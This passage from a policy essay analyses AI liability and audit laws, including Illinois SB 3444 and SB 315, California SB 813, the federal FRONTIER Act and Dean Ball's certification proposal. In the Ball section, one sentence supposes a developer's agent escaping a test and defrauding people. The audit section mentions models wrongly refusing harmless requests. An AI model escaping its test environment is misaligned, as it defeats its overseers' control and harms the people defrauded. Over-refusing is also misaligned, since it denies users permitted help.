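SB 3444 would therefore make the knowledge problem worse. Under ordinary negligence law, a court can find a developer careless because it never looked for dangerous users. Under SB 3444, that claim would usually fail, while a developer whose staff found such users and responded badly might still be liable. Likewise, a developer that promises and runs few pre-release tests would have less to fear from the recklessness exception than one that tests thoroughly and finds something alarming.

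SB 3444 would bind only courts applying Illinois law. If an attack took place in Texas, the victims could probably sue under Texas law, so the developer's incentives would depend on how many other states had adopted similar immunity.

### When the damages exceed what the developer can pay

One defence of shielding developers from liability for disasters is that it changes very little, because they could not pay damages on that scale anyway. Whether this applies to SB 3444 depends on how the bill's threshold compares with the developers' wealth.

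Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47bn a year and that investors had valued the company at $900bn. If a court awarded $10m to each of 100 victims, the total would be $1bn, or about eight days of that revenue. Anthropic could pay that, and probably several times as much. The shield would therefore remove an effective deterrent for disasters near the threshold.

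The argument is stronger for much larger disasters. Suppose an engineered disease did $5tn of damage. Anthropic's owners could lose at most the value of the company, which at the May valuation would be 18 percent of the harm. A safeguard that cut the probability of such a disaster by one in 10,000 would be worth $500m to society but only up to $90m to the owners.

Even that $90m is a substantial incentive, but immunity might not remove much of it. A company whose model had helped cause a pandemic would probably lose its customers and its permission to operate, so its owners could lose nearly everything even without a lawsuit. The shield would weaken the incentive most between these extremes, in disasters costing billions or tens of billions of dollars, which a leading developer could pay for and survive.

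Smaller developers reach the limit of what they can pay sooner. A company with $300m in assets could train a model that just passes the $100m threshold, and it could pay less than a third of a $1bn award. But a bill based on this argument would tie the protection to the developer's ability to pay, or require insurance instead, whereas SB 3444 gives a start-up the same protection as Google.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the critics

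*WIRED* made OpenAI's support for SB 3444 widely known in April 2026. In a passage quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), the magazine called this support an apparent shift in strategy, because OpenAI had previously concentrated on opposing bills that could make labs liable. Munis reports that an OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill's approach, saying it reduces the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

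Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", Munis reports. This overstates the bill's reach, since victims could still sue over recklessness and most smaller harms. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, more accurately described the bill as "a very weak requirement" in exchange for "near total protection" from liability for extreme events.

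Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected to the bill's standard of fault. Lior said that the defendant's state of mind typically doesn't matter for highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. It is far from certain that courts would treat AI development like blasting with dynamite, as this comparison assumes. But the bill would hold developers to a lower standard than even ordinary negligence does. Recklessness should be easier to prove than intent, especially if the developer's own records show that it knew of the danger.

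The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90 percent of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As the group described it, the question was about exemption in general, so the poll does not show what people thought of conditional immunity for rare disasters.

In May, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." OpenAI had backed the bill to help bring state rules into line with emerging national standards and had been "silent" on the safe harbour, she wrote, as quoted in a *Transformer* report reprinted in the May 15 edition of Miller's *It's just a bill*.

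That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's structure. SB 3444 requires a developer to publish the protocol and the report only if it wants the immunity, so without the safe harbour there would be almost nothing left in the bill to support. OpenAI had also sought liability protections from the White House in March 2025. But its letter to California shows that it had wanted common standards well before the controversy.

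OpenAI has since emphasised regulation. Its July statement, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), praises Illinois's audit requirement and proposes that federal testing should prevent harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". This is compatible with keeping lawsuits as a secondary safeguard, but the statement does not discuss whether victims should be able to sue. In September, Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

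SB 3444 never came to a vote. After its committee deadline was extended several times, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official bill history, *SB3444* (2026).

### Audits without immunity: SB 3261 and SB 315

Anthropic had backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would require a large developer to follow its published safety plan both before and after a model's release. The plan would have to be good enough to "prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk" if the developer carried it out. The bill would also forbid a large developer to use or deploy a frontier model that posed such a risk, and would require yearly audits.

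SB 3261 would require large chatbot providers to plan for cases where a chatbot seriously harms a child and to report them. The attorney general could seek fines, but the bill would not create a new claim for the family. This is more limited than Munis's description of the bill, which says it would make developers liable for such harm.

The legislature instead passed SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported. The Daily Herald reported that the House vote was unanimous and that five senators, all Republicans, voted against the bill. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

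Illinois's law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies mainly to frontier developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. From January 2028 they must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Each year an outside auditor must check whether they have done so. The auditor can see unredacted documents. It cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

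An audit of this kind addresses the problem in the Cox case, where only a lawsuit revealed that employees were ignoring the written policy. An auditor with access to internal records might discover a similar gap between policy and practice at an AI developer before anyone was hurt.

NetChoice, a technology trade association, opposed the audit requirement. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) called it "an impossible compliance obligation on an unrealistic timeline". Few people are qualified to do such audits yet. But the final law gives developers and auditors about 18 months from its signing to prepare, and two of the companies it would affect most had endorsed it.

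SB 315 gives developers no immunity in return. It gives victims no new right to sue over violations, but it preserves their existing rights. In the Chicago example, all 140 victims could bring negligence claims, and a published audit might help them show that the company had broken its own promises. Disclosure would then add to the pressure from lawsuits instead of replacing it.

The fines alone would add little pressure. Only the attorney general can seek them, and the maximum is $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one. In May, Anthropic's revenue was about $1m every 11 minutes. The law also does little about ordinary crime, because it defines catastrophic risk almost as narrowly as SB 3444 defines critical harm. The law's definition covers help with weapons of mass destruction but not a fraud or cyberattack that people direct.

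SB 315 also omits SB 3261's requirement that the plan be good enough to prevent unreasonable risk. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass every audit. To prevent that, someone other than the developer would have to decide what counts as adequate.

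## Protection in exchange for certification: Dean Ball's proposal and California SB 813

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, wants government-licensed private bodies to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that developers who pass be immune from tort suits over misuse. SB 813, a California bill introduced that spring, offered a similar exchange, but it became law in September 2026 without the immunity.

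### How Ball's system would work

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private standards bodies. Applicants must show technical and legal competence and independence from the AI industry.
2. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. Developers choose whether to join the system and which body to use.
3. The body audits each developer once a year and certifies those that meet its standards.
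4. Certification protects a developer from all tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The commission periodically audits the bodies and decides whether to renew their licences.

A developer would lose its protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifying body withdrew its certificate. Ordinary carelessness would not be enough, so if a certified developer's staff overlooked one alarming account, the victims would probably have no claim. People could still sue if the developer's own agent escaped from a test and defrauded them. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would apply as before.

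Ball wants several certifying bodies to compete, which should keep costs down and allow different standards for different products. But developers might then choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, the commission could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations, and every developer certified by that body would lose protection. In Ball's example, companies A and B both choose the same lenient body, and B's models cause a major harm. If the commission revokes the body's licence, A loses its protection along with B, so both companies have a reason to choose a stricter body from the start.

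This threat would have to be quite strong. In the first section's invented example, a developer with package B and an audited safe harbour pays $55m. If a lenient body certified the weaker package A for the same $5m audit fee, the developer would pay $35m, including the $20m of harm it bears even without lawsuits. Losing protection would add $60m in expected damages, so the lenient body is cheaper unless the chance of losing protection is more than one in three.

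The commission might hesitate to revoke a certifying body's licence if several leading developers used that body, because the careful ones would lose their protection from lawsuits too. Ball calls this rule a blunt instrument, for use only after serious misconduct. If revocation ended protection only for later injuries, the people whose injuries revealed the problem still couldn't sue.

Ball suggests two weaker forms of protection. One would cover only incidents below a threshold, such as $500m in property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above the threshold, the developer would have either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. This is roughly the reverse of Illinois's SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability only for disasters. Ball's version would preserve liability for large harms that a leading developer could pay for, but remove it for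 ordinary fraud and most shootings, the harms that other laws do least to prevent.

The other form is a rebuttable presumption against all tort claims, including those that don't involve misuse. Ball expects that some developers would not consider this enough reason to join.

### Is a developer like a phone company?

Ball's main argument for a shield is that AI, like the telephone network or electricity, is becoming a foundation for other technologies. People defrauded by phone can't sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Ball argues that no company could pay for every misuse of something so widely used.

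Liability usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, and Ball thinks almost anything is a foreseeable use of intelligence. He imagines a world of people without higher reasoning, where somebody finds a spring whose water makes people intelligent and starts selling it. He asks whether the seller should be liable for everything anyone does with that intelligence.

Negligence law would not go that far, because the owner of the spring may have had no reasonable precaution to take. A developer that runs its own model can refuse one request and grant the next. A phone company generally can't lawfully listen to customers' calls to look for fraud. Ball's own list of desirable safeguards includes monitoring usage for illicit requests, which nobody expects a power company to do.

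Even phone companies have acquired duties as their technical control has improved. Since 2021, American rules have required many of them to verify caller ID and maintain plans against illegal automated calls. If a company doesn't comply, the regulator can remove it from a national database, and other companies must then refuse its calls. Ball acknowledges that many industries with this kind of protection are also heavily regulated. The comparison therefore supports conditional immunity much more than the unconditional immunity that the White House recommended.

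It also works better for open-weight models, which the developer can't monitor after release. Ball fears that negligence would become strict liability in practice for these models, because a claimant could always argue that keeping the model closed would have been safer. Courts could avoid this by weighing the benefits of open release too, but they might not.

Ball doesn't want to leave misuse entirely to the police. If AI agents committed 10,000 frauds in a day, Ball writes, it would be unjust to make taxpayers bear the whole burden of responding. But Ball objects to having judges and juries without technical expertise set the standards, in whatever order cases arise. Claimants also tend to sue the richest company. Ball's example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If someone used Manus to cause harm, Anthropic would be the easiest company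 to sue, however small its part in the harm.

### How SB 813 lost its immunity

State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, and Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored it. Fathom also hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. McNerney's office said that developers who chose certification would receive "certain legal protections".

| Version | Who would approve certifiers or auditors | Effect in court |
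|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Complete defence to injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Rebuttable presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No special protection |
| June 2026 | A new state commission | No special protection |
| September 2026, as enacted | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

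The first version of SB 813 went further than Ball's proposal. It covered product failures as well as misuse, protected reckless companies, and extended to businesses that used a certified product. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The analysis also warns that businesses would avoid examining certified products, because knowing about a danger might later make the harm look intentional.

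McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would protect certified developers. A claimant could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. That is a low bar, so the presumption would probably have changed few cases.

The presumption was gone by January 2026. The trade group TechNet, which had opposed the bill from the start, now objected that it "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). That was a fair criticism of a voluntary scheme. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by June the bill had two levels of standards, a lower one for compliance with state law and a higher one for systems that substantially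 exceeded it. The legislature dropped both levels before passing the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, along with a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 does not require developers to hire an auditor. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

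This is close to ordinary negligence law. The Consumer Attorneys of California had opposed the original defence, arguing that courts could already consider whether a company followed good standards. A developer might still want an audit to show a jury, but an audit that found serious weaknesses could help the claimant instead. The state agency has until January 2028 to set its criteria for approving auditors, so the law is unlikely to affect safeguards much before then.

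### Compulsory verification in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, 2026. It would use licensed private verifiers, as Ball proposed, but make them compulsory for developers with at least $10bn in AI development spending and more than $5bn in revenue over three years. A verifier would report at least every six months on whether a developer's safeguards against catastrophic risks were adequate.

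The bill requires safety plans, audits and verifiers but does not offer immunity from tort suits in return. Developers would have to take part, so lawmakers would not need to offer legal protection as an incentive. A verifier's report might also be used as evidence in court, unless another provision prevented it. A good report could help show that the developer took reasonable care, and a warning the developer ignored could help show that it did not.

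The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had checked lacked adequate safeguards. But the verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable correction that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers more reason to report problems than a rule that punishes them for every failure. CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI supports the bill's audits.

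The bill covers help with cyber weapons as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, so it could apply to some cyberattacks directed by people. But it sets the same threshold for catastrophe as California's SB 53, so it would do little to support safeguards against ordinary fraud.

### Ohio's and Texas's safe harbours

Some existing laws reward companies for following a standard without requiring certification. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence to certain tort claims after a data breach if it maintained and followed a written security programme. The programme must reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as the one published by NIST, the federal standards institute. The business has to prove that it complied, so a written programme that it didn't follow should not be enough. In data breaches, as in AI misuse, a criminal usually causes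 the harm directly, and the dispute is about whether the company made it too easy.

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids, among other things, developing or deploying AI with intent to encourage crime or self-harm. Only the attorney general can enforce it. A company is not liable under the law if somebody else used its system for a forbidden purpose. It also has a defence if it finds its own violation through testing, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised framework such as NIST's. This second defence rewards companies for looking for problems. But both defences apply only to enforcement by the state, so they don't stop a victim from suing for negligence.

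Nobody seems to have measured well whether Ohio's law increased spending on security. The effect would be hard to isolate because ransomware and insurers' demands pushed businesses in every state to spend more. The Texas law is too new to judge. These laws show that legislators can write standards-based defences, but not that the defences lead businesses to add safeguards.

### Lenient auditors

The Judiciary Committee's analysis warned that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards. Pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for this concern. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors received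 a fixed fee from a common fund, and their readings were randomly checked.

Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. The new system made false reports of compliance about 80 percent less likely, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Measuring pollution is easier than judging an AI developer, but the result suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid affects safety as well as the accuracy of their reports.

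Fathom defends competition among verifiers, provided they are accountable for real-world outcomes. Ball's revocation rule is one form of accountability, but developers would still choose their own certifier. California's law lets auditors take market-rate fees from the developers they assess but forbids fees that depend on the result. An auditor could still worry about losing the next contract. Assigning auditors at random would address this better, though only a few organisations may have the expertise at first.

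### Standards that lag or stop too low

A certified developer could follow a standard that no longer matches the danger. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because an entire industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If tug owners had been immune whenever they met the industry standard, the cargo owners would have lost their case.

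Ball replies that private bodies can revise their standards faster than legislators can change a law. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act, which leaves the technical details to verifiers. Faster revision helps if someone notices the new danger, but it does less for the first victims of a method of misuse that no certifier had considered. BSA, a software trade group, worries that California's approach will diverge from international standards.

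A certified developer also gains little legal benefit from doing more than the standard requires. The committee feared a "check-the-box" approach to safety. Under negligence law, too, a company gains no further legal benefit once it has taken reasonable care, but it can't know in advance exactly what a jury will consider reasonable. That uncertainty can lead it to do more, sometimes too much. Certification removes the uncertainty, so what the standard requires matters much more. A higher tier of certification with stronger protection could restore some reward for extra care. California's abandoned two-tier plan might have worked this way if it had included legal protection.

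### Strict liability and insurance

Certification may prevent some harm, but it doesn't compensate the people who are still harmed. Ball notes that only about half of the money from tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal vaccine compensation scheme. But his proposal includes no such scheme, so people harmed by users who misuse a certified developer's model would often receive nothing.

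Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024) for strict liability for advanced AI, which would make developers pay damages more often. Developers would then have a reason to adopt even safeguards that no certifier had thought to require.

It is less clear whether strict liability would cover a user's deliberate crime. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives storage site in Alaska to hide their theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. The state's supreme court held the companies that stored the explosives strictly liable, partly because such thefts were foreseeable. A claimant could make the same argument about a model unusually useful to criminals, but courts would first have to accept that developing it is as dangerous as storing explosives.

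Weil also proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of disaster. Suppose a release has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $1tn in damage, which the developer could never pay, and a one in ten chance of causing a smaller accident. The expected loss from the disaster is $10m. If a court added $100m in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer's expected punitive damages would also be $10m, which it could reduce by making the release safer.

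Weil would support this with compulsory insurance, requiring more cover for more dangerous models. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect safeguards, much as certifiers do, but they would lose their own money if they were too lenient, while certifiers under Ball's system would risk only their licences and fees. But insurers are already starting to exclude AI risks. If none would sell affordable cover, compulsory insurance could stop useful releases, especially by small or open-weight developers.

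A legislature could also require insurance, protecting certified developers from ordinary negligence claims only if they carry a policy that pays victims without proof of fault. Developers' costs would be more predictable, and victims would receive some compensation, though they would still have to trace the harm to a particular model.

### What an audit would have to check

Audits are a sound condition for immunity only if they test how the safeguards work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements. The two highest levels aren't feasible yet, and only the top one could rule out significant deception by the company. Ball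 and Weil are both among the paper's more than 40 authors, though not every author endorses every claim.

An audit at the second level should have a good chance of catching a company that ignores its own written policy, as Cox did. It could still miss a determined effort to hide evidence. A legislature that granted full immunity based on such an audit would be assuming more certainty than auditors can currently provide.

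Brundage and colleagues say auditors should choose their own measures, protect their tests from gaming, and have access to company records and staff. The table applies those principles to the three main safeguards.

| Safeguard | What the auditor should check | When the developer should need a new check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Secret test requests, sent through every product and with no safety instructions from the customer; wrong refusals as well as harmful answers | After a significant change to the model |
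| Monitoring | Test accounts that imitate criminals, including banned users who return; a random sample of past alerts and what staff did about them | When alerts go unread for too long, or the company cuts the team sharply |
| Staged release | Test results and internal decisions from before each wider release; whether anyone overruled the safety staff | Before access goes beyond the users whom the certificate covers |

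Refusal training is the easiest of the three to test, because an auditor can send the same requests to every developer's model. The auditor should also count refusals of harmless requests, or a developer could pass by making its model less useful. The number of alerts alone doesn't show how well monitoring works, so the auditor needs to follow individual cases from the first warning to the final decision. That would have been the useful check at Tumbler Ridge. Staged release is harder to verify from outside, since the important evidence is managers' reasons for thinking a wider release was safe.

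The yearly audit Ball proposes is too infrequent for monitoring. The paper warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends automated checks between full assessments. If the certificate lasted a year regardless, a developer could cut its investigations team the day after passing and remain immune for the rest of the year.

Under the first version of SB 813, protection depended on whether the model was certified when the victim was injured. The developer of an open-weight model could therefore lose protection years after release, when it had no way to improve the safeguards. A fairer rule for these models would base certification on the tests and decisions made before release.
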